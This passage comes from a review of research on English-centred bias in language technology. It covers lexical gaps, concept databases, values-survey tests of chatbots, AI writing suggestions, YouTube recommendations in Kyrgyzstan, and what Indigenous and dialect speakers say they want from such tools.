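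As evidence, they report that 83% of papers accepted between 2013 and 2021 at ACL, the main conference on language technology, were explicitly or implicitly about English. The figure comes from *Primum Non Nocere*, in which Schwartz (2022) measured something narrower. Of the 9,602 abstracts he collected from several leading conferences and journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics, 83% named no language, and he took essentially all of these to be about English.

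The true share for English could be higher or lower, because the 83% excludes abstracts that name English but includes those about "multilingual" systems that list no languages. The imbalance is still clear, since fewer than 20 abstracts named an African language other than Arabic, and none named an Indigenous language of South America.

### Whether a missing word is an injustice

Helm and colleagues also make a moral claim, that this bias contributes to epistemic injustice, the British philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for a wrong done to people as knowers. Fricker described two main forms. In testimonial injustice, a listener's prejudice leads them to believe a speaker less than they should. In hermeneutical injustice, people are at an unfair disadvantage because their society lacks the concepts to understand their experience. Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, who left her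 job at Cornell University in the 1970s because of a professor's advances. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she struggled to explain why she had left, since the term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist.

Helm and colleagues classify lexical gaps as a form of hermeneutical injustice. They argue that when English is the norm, many people's social realities go unrecognised. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) extends the idea to training data that lacks the words for a community's concepts.

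But a Swahili speaker is not in Wood's position, because she has the word *wali* and understands what she is eating. The concept is missing from a database, which she may never use. Gaps between languages are also universal, and most of them wrong no one. The lack of an English word for *teina*, for example, does not wrong the Māori. On the wider definition, a language with no digital text would suffer an injustice even if its speakers wanted no technology, which is how Bird describes many oral communities.

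The charge is stronger when speakers depend on a tool to make themselves understood. The philosopher Kristie Dotson argued in 2012 that people can suffer an injustice even when they have the concepts they need, if others persist in using inadequate ones. A translation system could spread this problem by imposing one group's categories on a conversation between two people who both have more adequate ones.

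Suppose an asylum seeker says that the police arrested her younger brother. The official asks, "What happened to your brother?", but this is translated as a question about her elder brother. She answers that she has none, and the official decides that she made up the younger one. Helm and colleagues point to harm from translation errors in real asylum cases in the journal version of their paper.

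This would be a grave harm, but it doesn't fit neatly into either of Fricker's forms of epistemic injustice. The official may not be prejudiced, and no concept is missing, since English speakers can easily say "younger brother". *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) offers a better description, classing unequal quality across languages as a problem of access that arises because developers gave some languages a low priority. On this account, the wrong lies in a decision the developers could have made differently.

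A missing word in a database can become part of an epistemic injustice if people rely on the system for something important and the word is missing because developers left those people out. The missing word is not one by itself. Most published examples meet the condition about exclusion better than the one about reliance.

### A database built on concepts

Giunchiglia proposes to remedy this with the Universal Knowledge Core (UKC), a database that organises words around concepts instead of around English. Raw rice has one entry, linked to *mchele* and *kome*, and cooked rice has another, linked to *wali* and *gohan*. The database can record that English has no everyday word for either. It holds word lists for more than 2,000 languages, though many of the lists are incomplete.

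Khishigsuren and colleagues built such a layer for family words. They started with the features that languages use to tell relatives apart, such as the relative's gender, the speaker's gender and who is older. They generated combinations of these features and kept only those that some language has a word for, which left 198 concepts. They then filled in words and gaps from the American anthropologist George Murdock's 1970 survey, the online dictionary Wiktionary and native speakers of ten languages.

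The resource covers 699 languages, with 1,911 words and 37,370 gaps. When speakers checked the gaps that software had inferred from Wiktionary, 99 to 100% were correct. But for more than 500 of the languages, the main source was Murdock's data, which records patterns without the words themselves. For those languages the resource lists only what they lack, much as the phrase "unwritten language" describes a language by what it lacks. The gaps are still useful, because they mark where a translation system should not look for a single word.

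The UKC does not translate anything. Researchers can use it to test translation systems or to supplement a model's training data.

LiveLanguage is the wider initiative around the UKC, with a catalogue of word lists that anyone can download. In their journal article, Helm and colleagues say that local representatives lead in deciding what its projects need, and that communities receive tools and training and keep the intellectual property. Koch and colleagues, the same four people, made more modest claims in another 2024 paper. They wrote that LiveLanguage's activities "are not the result of co-design approaches", that it shares the English-centred WordNet format with other European projects, and that it works with communities mainly through universities. The principles in the journal article may describe the initiative's aims more accurately than its practice.

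The best example of local involvement is a Scottish Gaelic lexicon of about 10,000 words. Local language experts helped create it and included terms with no direct English translation. Gaelic has only about 50,000 speakers, so the project shows that detailed work on a small language is possible. The experts are only part of the community, though, and Gaelic has institutions and public support that most small languages lack.

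### Five layers

Koch and colleagues also proposed a model that divides language technology into five layers, each of which people could redesign. In *Plurification in/of language technology*, Koch and Giunchiglia (2026) use the model to sort recent attempts to bring culture into the field, and find that most change a system's output or its data but do not address questions of power and ownership. The table shows the model alongside what Koch and colleagues reported about LiveLanguage.

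| Layer | What it includes | LiveLanguage in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Technological core | Algorithms, model designs, data formats | WordNet format, reworked around concepts |
| Knowledge domain | Languages, texts and word lists | Over 2,000 word lists, many incomplete |
| Knowledge ecologies | Laws, ethics, local ideas of knowledge | Co-design not yet applied |
| Political economies | Funding, labour, ownership | Seeks fairer terms with communities |
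| Contexts of use | Where and how people use the tools | Mainly university partners; co-design not yet applied |

The model is a checklist that helps separate problems that need different people to solve them. An engineer can give cooked rice its own entry, but only a contract or a law can settle who owns the Swahili word list. The model does not predict which layer matters most, and Koch and Giunchiglia chose their examples to illustrate it.

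### Whether one shared layer can be neutral

Koch and Giunchiglia describe the UKC as a "language-neutral semantic layer". Giunchiglia is assessing his own system, and the way its builders made the family concepts gives reason to doubt that it is neutral. The features came largely from a survey by one American, George Murdock. The native speakers who checked the concepts were all fluent in English and read the descriptions in English. The anthropologist David Schneider argued in 1984 that scholars such as Murdock had mistaken a European and American idea of kinship, built on blood and marriage, for a universal one.

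According to Te Aka, the Māori word *teina* also covers a same-sex cousin from a junior branch of the family. The UKC's builders treat siblings and cousins as separate areas, so they would have to split one Māori idea between several entries or add a new entry for a junior relative of the same sex. Some Native American languages pose a deeper problem. Their speakers cannot say "mother" without saying whose mother, so a free-standing concept of "mother" already departs from how they talk.

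Kraft and Soulier (2024), in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof*, make a related objection to the assumption that adding structured knowledge to a language model makes it more objective. Someone has to decide what counts as a separate concept, and does so from a particular cultural perspective.

The alternatives have their own biases. Bird suggests using regional trade languages as hubs, which Helm and colleagues welcome. A Swahili hub would preserve the difference between raw and cooked rice, but a small language mapped to Swahili or Hindi could lose distinctions, just as Swahili does when mapped to English. The method of Jung and colleagues needs no fixed list of concepts, but it depends on models trained mostly on the web's dominant languages.

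Even if no shared layer is neutral, some are better than others. Unlike a fixed list of English meanings, the UKC lets its builders add a concept when a new language needs one and mark a gap instead of forcing a false match. How much this helps Māori speakers depends on whether they can change the entry for *teina* themselves or have to persuade a university in Italy to do it.

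## Experiments on whether AI systems favour Western culture

Controlled experiments can show how a finished system treats people, which we cannot learn from finding that a word database has no entry for cooked rice. Researchers give a system the same task many times, changing one thing, such as the country named in the question, and compare the results to isolate a cause. But they usually test a few models on artificial tasks, and developers may replace those models within months.

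### Putting a values survey to a chatbot

The most common test borrows questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in about 120 countries about religion, family, politics and trust. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its questions to draw a map of the world's cultures. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values such as tolerance and gender equality. To place a model on the map, researchers:

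1. average each country's answers to the ten questions and put them on a common scale;
2. find the two combinations of answers that best separate the countries, and use these as the axes;
3. ask the model the same questions, in several wordings;
4. combine its answers by the same formula and see which countries are nearest.

In 2023 Atari and colleagues reported that language models' answers to psychological tests most resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. In 2024 Tao and colleagues found that five of OpenAI's GPT models all fell near English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the cultural map. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), asking a model to answer as someone from a particular country helped for 71 to 81% of countries in the later versions but did not remove the Western lean.

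### Current models

Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, compared four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) with surveys from 40 countries. They asked each model to estimate what share of people would choose each answer. When the question mentioned only "a population of adults", the models' answers placed countries an average of 0.49 to 0.62 units from their real positions on the map. When it named the country, the distance fell to between 0.15 and 0.24.

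Countries are on average 0.40 units from the centre of the map, so a model that always gave the exact world average would be off by 0.40 on average. The models' default answers were worse, but not by a huge margin. More importantly, the models contain a lot of information about other countries' values that they do not use until someone names the country.

Three of the four models still placed countries too far towards self-expression, by 0.04 to 0.12 units. Four of the five countries they placed least accurately were Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. A shortage of text doesn't obviously explain this, at least for Japan and South Korea. The models' picture of a country was also 4.5 to 7 years behind its latest survey on average.

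*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found a larger tilt on a single question, whether people put the individual or the group first. On a five-point scale, the models' answers were more individualist than the self-reports of people in the same countries, by 0.92 points for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The way a model is prompted greatly affects how closely its answers match people's. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 survey questions to four models in seven languages, covering 13 countries. When the prompt was in English and named no country, the gap between the models' answers and people's was between 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each kind of prompt reduced that gap, and a minus sign means that the gap grew.

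| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in the local language, no country named | −0.005 | −0.010 | 0.012 | −0.034 |
| "The user is from this country" | 0.007 | 0.018 | 0.038 | −0.007 |
| "Answer as a person from this country" | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.059 | 0.020 |
| "Predict how a person from this country would answer" | 0.073 | 0.019 | 0.075 | 0.034 |

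The best prompt closed only about a fifth of the gap. Part of the remaining gap is unavoidable, because the researchers compared one answer with the spread of a whole population's answers. The gains were largest on religion, gender roles and work, and smallest on trust in institutions and democracy.

### Whether the measurements are stable

A serious objection to these tests is that a model's answers depend on how researchers ask the questions. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave 180 survey questions to five leading models. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. These changes often shifted the answers by more than the typical difference between countries.

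Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. The original test made the model choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another. GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others when Khan and colleagues offered no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when they added one.

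Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the work of Tao and colleagues on 12 models, including Chinese ones and one trained for Arabic. For each model and question they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

(σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

σ_seed is how much the answer varies when researchers repeat an identical question, σ_prompt is how much it varies when they reword the instructions, and σ_culture is how much the models differ from one another. The ratio is (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture. If the three values are 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0, the ratio is 1.2, and the noise is larger than the difference the test is supposed to detect. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases. Changing only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, moved one model by 2.4 units on the researchers' map, about as far as some countries are from each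 other.

Still, all ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place on the map were in its self-expression half. The two results are compatible because σ_culture measures the spread between models, not between countries. If every model leans the same way, the spread is small and the ratio is high. The ratio therefore undermines claims that one company's model is more Western than another's, but not the claim that they all lean the same way.

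Nguyen and Ahmad could not place the other two because these models did not answer some questions. Llama 3.1-8B gave no rating for homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT, the Arabic model, did not answer the question about national pride. Safety training probably explains these refusals, which remove the questions on which cultures differ most. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked everything in English, and they suspect that the Western lean comes partly from the test.

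### Which values a model should have

Even if a test gives stable results, national averages are a poor standard of comparison because they treat each country as a single culture. Kunwinjku speakers, for example, are grouped with all other Australians, if the survey reaches them. A model could match a country's average and still misjudge most of the people who live there. Two Western scholars also chose which differences between people the map's axes would show.

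It is also unclear that a model should match average opinion. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers with polls in India and the United States. Asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country, 53% of Indians said it would be somewhat or very good, and 17% said very bad. Among Americans, 63% said very bad. Sarvam-M, a model made for Indian users, gave "very bad" a probability of 98%, so it was further from Indian opinion than Americans were. But a model that matched Indian opinion would endorse military rule about half the time, which would hardly be an improvement.

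Another defence is that a model may fairly adapt its answers to its user. Someone who writes in English and doesn't say where they live could well be American, and guessing a person's values from their language would be presumptuous, since a French speaker may live in Quebec or Senegal. But if models were adapting to their users, asking a question in Hindi or Arabic should bring their answers closer to those of Hindi or Arabic speakers. In tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, switching languages hardly had this effect. *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the language of a prompt does change what a model treats as politically neutral, but that no language has a fixed lean across topics, so two languages that differ on one issue may swap sides on the next.

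This defence works best for contested moral questions, where it is reasonable for a model not to repeat the majority view. It works less well for everyday matters, such as a writing assistant assuming that a person's favourite festival is Christmas, because no moral principle requires that assumption.

### Indians and Americans writing with AI

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports a Cornell experiment on how AI suggestions affect people's own writing. The researchers recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own countries, and randomly assigned them to write with or without suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote three short texts in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and a fourth asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The suggestions appeared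 in grey as people typed, and they could accept one by pressing tab.

With AI, the Indians' average time per text fell by 35%, from 278 to 180 seconds, and the Americans' by 30%, from 232 to 161 seconds. The difference between these reductions was not statistically significant.

The paper nevertheless concludes that Americans benefited more, because they gained more speed from each suggestion they accepted. Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions they saw and Americans 19%, and AI supplied 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'. Indians may have gained less per suggestion because the suggestions suited them less, or because they relied on them more. Agarwal and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because Indians edited suggestions in 63.5% of their texts and Americans in 59.4%. But their significance test treated 100 resamples of the same 260 texts as independent observations,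 and a four-point gap in a sample that size could easily be chance.

The evidence on style is stronger. Software converted each text into a list of numbers so that the similarity between texts could be measured. The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. A program trained to identify the writer's country was right for 90.6% of texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. On the emails, which mention no food or festivals, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%, not much better than guessing. Better grammar does not explain the change, since AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

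AI also made the texts within each group more alike, so some of the effect is a general loss of variety. To test whether AI moved writing towards American style, the researchers compared each group's AI-assisted texts with the other group's unassisted ones. The Indians' writing moved towards unassisted American writing more than the Americans' moved towards unassisted Indian writing, but both shifts were small.

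The content changed as well. Without AI, one Indian described Diwali as a time to worship the goddess Laxmi and set off firecrackers over at least four days. With AI, another wrote of "happiness and warmth" and of families exchanging gifts. A description of biryani written without AI mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and date chutney, while one written with AI praised its "rich flavors and spices". People's choices of topic changed much less. The model always suggested pizza or sushi as the first food, but only three of the 36 food essays that Indians wrote with AI were about sushi, compared with none of the 24 they wrote without it. It always suggested Christmas as the first festival, which 14% of the Indians chose with AI and 12.5% without.

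### Russian videos for Kyrgyz children

A system can also favour a dominant culture that isn't Western. *Empire Amplifier* (Escher, Yrysov and colleagues, 2026) studied YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, a former Soviet republic, where parents blamed the site for their children's preference for Russian. One family blocked popular Russian bloggers, then found the children watching videos in English.

The researchers wrote programs that imitated users, ran them on computers in Kyrgyzstan, and recorded what YouTube recommended. Students from a university in Bishkek, the capital, labelled the languages in 10,741 videos. Simulated new users saw about as many Kyrgyz videos as Russian ones on the home page, both in Bishkek and in Kochkor, a village where hardly anyone speaks Russian.

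Popular children's search terms returned more Russian and fewer Kyrgyz videos than adults' terms did, even when the researchers searched equally often in both languages. Terms spelled the same in both languages, such as "TikTok" and "Harry Potter", returned mostly Russian results.

In another test, each program watched ten videos and then made eight choices while browsing. Programs that had watched Russian children's videos kept getting mostly Russian recommendations, and those that had watched Kyrgyz videos for adults kept getting mostly Kyrgyz ones. But after ten Kyrgyz children's videos, the share of Kyrgyz recommendations fell, and by the eighth choice English and wordless videos were both more common. This drop disappeared when the program first watched Kyrgyz videos for adults, as might happen when a child uses a parent's phone.

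A lack of Kyrgyz material does not explain this, since two children's channels alone offer more than 1,300 hours. Escher and colleagues could not inspect YouTube's software, and the cause may simply be that Russian videos are more popular across the region, but the effect for a Kyrgyz parent is the same. The pattern did not hold when the researchers repeated the audit in Algeria, another former colony, where YouTube mostly recommended recitations of the Quran, not videos in French.

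### Whether local data reduces the tilt

If the bias came only from a shortage of local text, models trained on such text should do better. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal and colleagues compared six models built for India with six general ones. In the basic test, the United States was closer to India on the cultural map than any of the Indian models were. Asking in Hindi or telling the model to answer as an average Indian barely changed the Indian models' answers to opinion questions.

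Training language models on Indian text did not reliably improve their knowledge of Indian customs. On questions about these customs, Sarvam-M scored 79%, while Mistral 3.1, the French model it was built from, scored 81%. Gajendra scored 45%, down from its parent model's 57%. Only Aryabhatta improved on its parent, scoring 53% against 50%. In a writing study with 115 Indians, suggestions from Sarvam-M made people's writing more uniform and less specific, much as GPT-4o's did.

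Local data may still be useful despite these results. Several of the Indian models were general models to which their makers added Indian text at a late stage. Agarwal and colleagues blame the scarcity of text by Indians about Indian life, above all in the first and longest stage of training. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment by AlKhamissi and colleagues with Arabic and English. Models matched a country's survey answers better when their original training included suitable text and the questions were in that country's main language. Translated text would probably help less, because American text translated into Hindi still describes American habits.

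### What this means for developers who want more data

Developers who ask communities for data often say they need it to make AI less Western. For large countries, the experiments only partly support this claim. Naming a country brought current models much closer to its people's survey answers, so part of the problem is the models' default behaviour. A developer can change that without collecting more text from people in Thailand or India. One suggestion from the writing experiment is that an application could ask users for a profile or samples of their own writing. This would help, but it means collecting personal data from the same people. On YouTube, a language filter would help Kyrgyz children more than additional cartoons would.

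The case for new data is stronger where models have little information to draw on. It is also stronger for systems that infer what people are doing from phone sensors, because these systems often work badly outside the country where developers trained them. The latest World Values Survey covered only 66 countries, and its averages are almost no guide to the values of a community whose language has 2,000 speakers. Tests that rely on the survey therefore cannot show whether new data helped in the communities where it might add most.

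Koch and Giunchiglia doubt that adding examples of "other cultures" can align a model with those cultures, because cultures change and their members disagree. They want local people to help decide what counts as knowledge and as a good answer. That would also make the developers' claim testable. A developer could ask speakers which mistakes matter to them before recording anyone, and afterwards ask the same speakers whether the system had stopped making those mistakes.

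## What speakers say they want: interviews, surveys and fieldwork

Some researchers have asked speakers which technology they want, and a few have lived alongside them to find out. This work can uncover wishes and objections that never appear in a dataset, and people's reasons for them. It is a poor guide to how common those views are, because most studies reach a few dozen volunteers, who often care more about their language than their neighbours do.

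### What researchers in Australia learned

Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson (2024), in *It's how you do things that matters*, interviewed 17 researchers who worked on language technology in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities. The hour-long interviews took place between October 2022 and June 2023. All 17 said that a project "must start with a community need", and that outsiders need long relationships to recognise one.

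Most interviewees said that the communities they worked with mainly wanted to pass their culture on to younger generations. Several wanted better ways to search old recordings in archives. Interviewees also advised technologists to show people existing tools and let them experiment, instead of arriving with a solution. "Apps and websites are disposable," one said, so a project should leave its data in an archive that the community can still open years later.

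This advice is awkward for researchers, who advance by publishing methods that work for many languages. Some interviewees suggested designing a tool with one community and then offering its "digital shell" to others to fill and adapt.

Most of the interviewees were talking about communities they did not belong to. Twelve were not Indigenous, five were Aboriginal and none was a Torres Strait Islander. Cooper and colleagues, who all worked at Google, began with researchers they knew and asked them to suggest others, so people with similar ideas about good practice may have recommended one another. The interviewees' agreement is good evidence of what experienced fieldworkers advise, but only indirect evidence of what speakers want.

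### Views from the Americas

For *Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages*, Mager, Mager and colleagues (2023) asked 12 questions of 22 activists, teachers and community leaders from Indigenous peoples of the Americas, and held longer conversations with two of them. A strong majority thought machine translation would benefit their language, for instance in hospitals and government offices. Seventeen said their community placed no restrictions on sharing its language with outsiders.

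They agreed less about how to build such a system. Ten of the 22 opposed releasing an experimental version, and some of them feared learners would pick up its mistakes. When asked who should own the data, respondents named the community in about 29% of answers, participating speakers in 21% and the outside researchers in 17%. One respondent's people could not access recordings of their own language held by academics and libraries.

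When Mager and colleagues asked which topics might cause damage, most respondents named none, but religion was the next most common answer. Some feared that a translation system would reveal ceremonial secrets, and others feared that it would spread Western religion. This is a problem for developers who train systems on Bible translations. In Zoquipan, the Mexican community to which Manuel Mager belongs, Christians' use of a Bible translated by SIL caused conflict within the community.

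Another worry was that a good translation system would expose some communities, because they discuss their plans in a language that outsiders cannot follow.

*Should AI be used with the Cherokee language?* (Davin, Dornburg and Francis, 2026) reports a much less favourable result from a survey of 91 Cherokee people at a celebration held by the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians in June 2026. Opponents of using generative AI to teach Cherokee outnumbered supporters by four to one. Their most common written concern was the environmental impact of data centres. One person wrote that "it's rude to use AI when real, human speakers exist", and others feared that companies would learn the language from its speakers and then charge a subscription to teach it.

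The two groups answered different questions. Cherokee speakers already teach Cherokee and value that work, whereas a hospital translation system may do a job that nobody does now. The Cherokee survey also came after three more years of public argument about AI.

### Two larger surveys

For *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages in autumn 2023. Such speakers usually know Standard German too. Respondents rated how useful they would find various tools for their dialect, though most of these tools did not exist.

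| Tool | Where dialect comes in | Found it useful |
|---|---|---|
| Voice assistant that understands dialect | Input | 71% |
| Speech to written Standard German | Input | 61% |
| Speech to written dialect | Both | 58% |
| Translation from dialect to Standard German | Input | 52% |
| Voice assistant that answers in dialect | Output | 48% |
| Search engine that accepts dialect | Input | 43% |
| Spelling or grammar checker | Both | 25% |

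Respondents generally preferred tools that understand dialect to tools that produce it. About two thirds opposed a standard spelling for their dialect, and several said that a spellchecker would push them towards someone else's version of it. The 115 respondents who worked to preserve their dialect rated many of the tools higher than other respondents did, but excluding their answers barely changed the ranking of the tools.

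People may not use a tool they call useful. *Versteasch du mi?* (2026) predicts that speakers of the German dialects of South Tyrol, in northern Italy, will use Standard German with their devices because they know it well and associate technology with standard languages.

In Indonesia, Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?*, collected 811 valid responses in late 2024 from speakers of 70 of the country's 700 or more local languages. They turned the ratings for each tool into a score between 0 and 1:

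score = (3 × "very important" + 2 × "important" + 1 × "not very important") / (3 × all answers)

Search engines for local languages scored highest at 0.860, followed by translation at 0.771, and digital assistants scored lowest at 0.664. The researchers derived the translation score from a differently worded question, so its second place is less certain. The most requested translation was from people's own language into Indonesian, the national language.

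The German respondents, by contrast, were evenly split over search engines and liked assistants best. A developer who used one country's survey to decide what to build first in the other would therefore choose the wrong tool.

About 11% of the Indonesians surveyed opposed the use of public text or recordings to build tools for local languages. People who knew about privacy problems or bias in AI were not noticeably more likely to be opposed. Al Kautsar and colleagues list concern about data colonialism among the possible reasons, but they did not ask respondents why they were opposed.

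Only 17 respondents spoke languages that were close to dying out, and they rated every tool except search well below the average. A government official also told the researchers about the Beilel community, which had declined offers to revive its language. Only five pairs of siblings there still understand it, and barely. Al Kautsar and colleagues conclude that developers urgently need to build tools before other languages reach this stage. Seventeen respondents and one official's account are thin evidence for that conclusion, and the Beilel may have stopped using their language for reasons that no software would have changed.

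The researchers distributed the survey online through their professional networks, which included language teachers and promoters of local languages. Nearly all the respondents used computers or phones regularly, so the survey provides little evidence about Indonesians who do not.

### Bird's argument and the guided tours

Bird has a more radical doubt about the whole enterprise, since he thinks speech recognition and machine translation suit contact languages and not oral ones. Besides the point that speakers of an oral language use a contact language with outsiders, his reasoning in *Must NLP be Extractive?* (2024) runs roughly as follows:

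1. Much of what people mean in an oral language depends on surroundings and knowledge that they share, and many of their words have no equivalent outside the region.
2. They also vary and mix their languages, while developers need a standard version with a standard spelling.
3. Translation will therefore be poor, and companies will respond by asking the community for more data.

Bird illustrates this with a conversation about a woman in Switzerland who wanted to learn traditional cooking from her grandmother in Nigeria. An African scholar thought a translation app would solve the problem. Bird asked which of more than 20 Yoruba dialects it would use, how it would handle ingredients with no English name, and whether anyone would train it on family conversations. The woman already mixed some Yoruba into her English and wanted to learn more, so Bird would rather build something that helped her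 learn. Yoruba is an odd example because it has tens of millions of speakers and a long written literature, but the difficulties he raises would be greater in a smaller language.

Bird's alternative came out of his time at Kabulwarnamyo, in Arnhem Land. He once invited Kamarrang Stuart Guymala, a ranger and his main language teacher, to come and do "language work". The other rangers burst out laughing, because their word for work means ceremonial or physical labour, while Bird's work involved drawing in notebooks and drinking tea.

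Bird then noticed that local people showed newcomers around the settlement to keep them safe and stop them disturbing sacred sites. This gave him the idea for his eight recorded tours. On each tour he walked in front along a fixed route with 18 stops, including a spring, a helipad and the founder's grave, and asked "what's that?" while local people explained each place.

The result was 1 hour and 41 minutes of speech that makes sense only in the place it describes. A learner standing in the pandanus grove can see which leaves the speaker means, but a developer with only the sound file cannot. Bird made the recordings incomplete on purpose, so that newcomers would have to ask local people to explain the rest.

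People had often stayed away from Bird's earlier activities, but this time everyone was keen, and one man asked to record his tour again. Many liked that it involved no writing, because a recent standard spelling had made people afraid of making mistakes. Guymala asked Bird to give him the tour in Australian English so that he could guide visitors that way, since his Aboriginal English carries less prestige.

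The activities people attend are better evidence of what they want than the boxes they tick on a form, especially when they have stayed away before. But Bird paid the guides, a local family had adopted him, and he judged the success of his own activity. He also draws conclusions about thousands of languages from one small settlement.

Other evidence supports part of his argument. Some interviewees in Australia stressed the importance of Aboriginal English and the creoles, which many communities use to deal with schools and clinics. *Designing Speech Technologies for Australian Aboriginal English* (2025) adds that these varieties are central to Indigenous identity in a country where colonisation has led to the extinction of most ancestral languages. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), a study of 42 students mostly from Curaçao and Aruba, participants typically preferred Papiamento with family and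 friends, Dutch at university and English with AI. They may prefer English with AI because it works best in that language, so they might choose differently if it worked equally well in Papiamento.

The German survey is harder to reconcile with his view. Its respondents already have excellent tools in Standard German, yet most wanted machines to understand their spoken dialect too.

### Speakers who want everything

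Many speakers object to keeping their language out of mainstream technology. Aili Keskitalo, a former president of the Sámi Parliament in Norway, told a United Nations internet forum in June 2025 that she claimed the right to live fully in her language "in e-mails, in voice assistants, in learning apps", and eventually in AI systems (transcript in Digital Watch, *Open Forum #73 Indigenous Peoples Languages in a Digital Age*, 2025).

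Sjur Nørstebø Moshagen, who has built Sámi language tools for 20 years, told the same meeting that his team can make a spellchecker but cannot install it in online office programs so that it behaves as people expect. He said the technology was not the obstacle and blamed ignorance or negligence by the platforms' owners. For these speakers, the harm comes from companies that keep out a community's own tools, which collecting more data would not fix.

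The Sámi languages have dictionaries and school materials, so Bird might accept them as a different case. Livonian, an Indigenous language of Latvia, is harder to treat that way because it has fewer than 20 speakers. Yet Valts Ernštreits, who campaigns for Livonian, told the forum that his institute builds digital resources for it. The Beilel and the Livonians have similarly few speakers but want opposite things, so the number of speakers does not determine what a community wants.

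Wanting good tools can mean accepting uncomfortable data collection. Lars Ailo Bongo, a Sámi professor of health technology, pointed out that software that adapts lessons to each child needs cognitive tests that work in Sámi. To develop these tests, researchers would have to test Sámi children, and earlier scientists used intelligence research to portray Indigenous people as inferior. Bongo favours the research under strict supervision because, without it, AI will improve schools and clinics for the majority while his people fall further behind.

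A teacher of Chakma, a language of Bangladesh, told the interviewers for *Re-educating Educated Ones* (2026) that he could not find the language in AI, so he and his colleagues were trying to teach it themselves. In AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), Chenai Chair recalls that people in Africa fought to create datasets of their own languages, and that others laughed at them when they raised AI before the pandemic. She does not welcome the sudden interest of funders either, and advises people to "follow the money". An article from Nanyang Technological University (2025) lists poor access to health information and teaching materials in African languages among the effects of neglect.

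Even researchers who consult speakers may give their answers little weight. In *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) collected forms from native speakers and local technologists for a study of which African languages are ready for AI safety tests. But they put every language missing from an existing translation test, except Nigerian Pidgin, in the lowest category, so speakers' answers could not have moved those languages up.

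### Who may speak for a community

Communities disagree with one another, and developers can respect that by asking each one what it wants. *Not always about you* (2022) describes two communities under the pseudonyms Elephant and Coyote. Companies offered to collaborate with Elephant, while Coyote refused to hand over data because outside researchers had harmed it in the past and a government-funded effort had tried to destroy its language.

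Disagreement inside a community is harder to deal with, because the developer has to decide whose answer counts. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026), on the Hakka language, notes that communities "are not internally homogeneous". The people who come to a workshop may want different things from those who stay at home. Participants in a project on Gondi, a language of central India, wanted to standardise it. *Learnings from Technological Interventions in a Low Resource Language* (2022) acknowledges that most of them were bilingual and educated, which may explain why.

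Cooper and colleagues recommend that developers work through organisations that represent speakers, partly because an organisation can bargain with a developer on more equal terms than one speaker can. One example is the addition of Inuktut, an Inuit language of Canada, to Google Translate in 2024. Radio Canada International's *Inuktut becomes 1st Indigenous language spoken in Canada* reports that Google first established that its model could handle the language and then consulted speakers and Inuit Tapiriit Kanatami, which represents about 70,000 Inuit. Engineers had also considered Cree, which has more speakers, but found fewer websites to draw on.

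So the project started with the available data, the opposite of what the Australian interviewees recommend. The consultation still mattered because Inuktut has two writing systems. A Google employee told the Canadian press that without the organisation's help, Google could have launched in only one, which would have undermined the organisation's work. The organisation's president, Natan Obed, said in Medicine Hat News (2024) that the addition "empowers Inuit to interact more fully in the digital world".

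Mager and colleagues point out that some peoples have no representative body. Others have several, or have members who do not trust the one they have. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (Pine, 2026), written with two organisations that support Indigenous languages, therefore suggests that communities ask companies how they check that the speakers they consult have the "mandate and authority" to share what belongs to the whole community.

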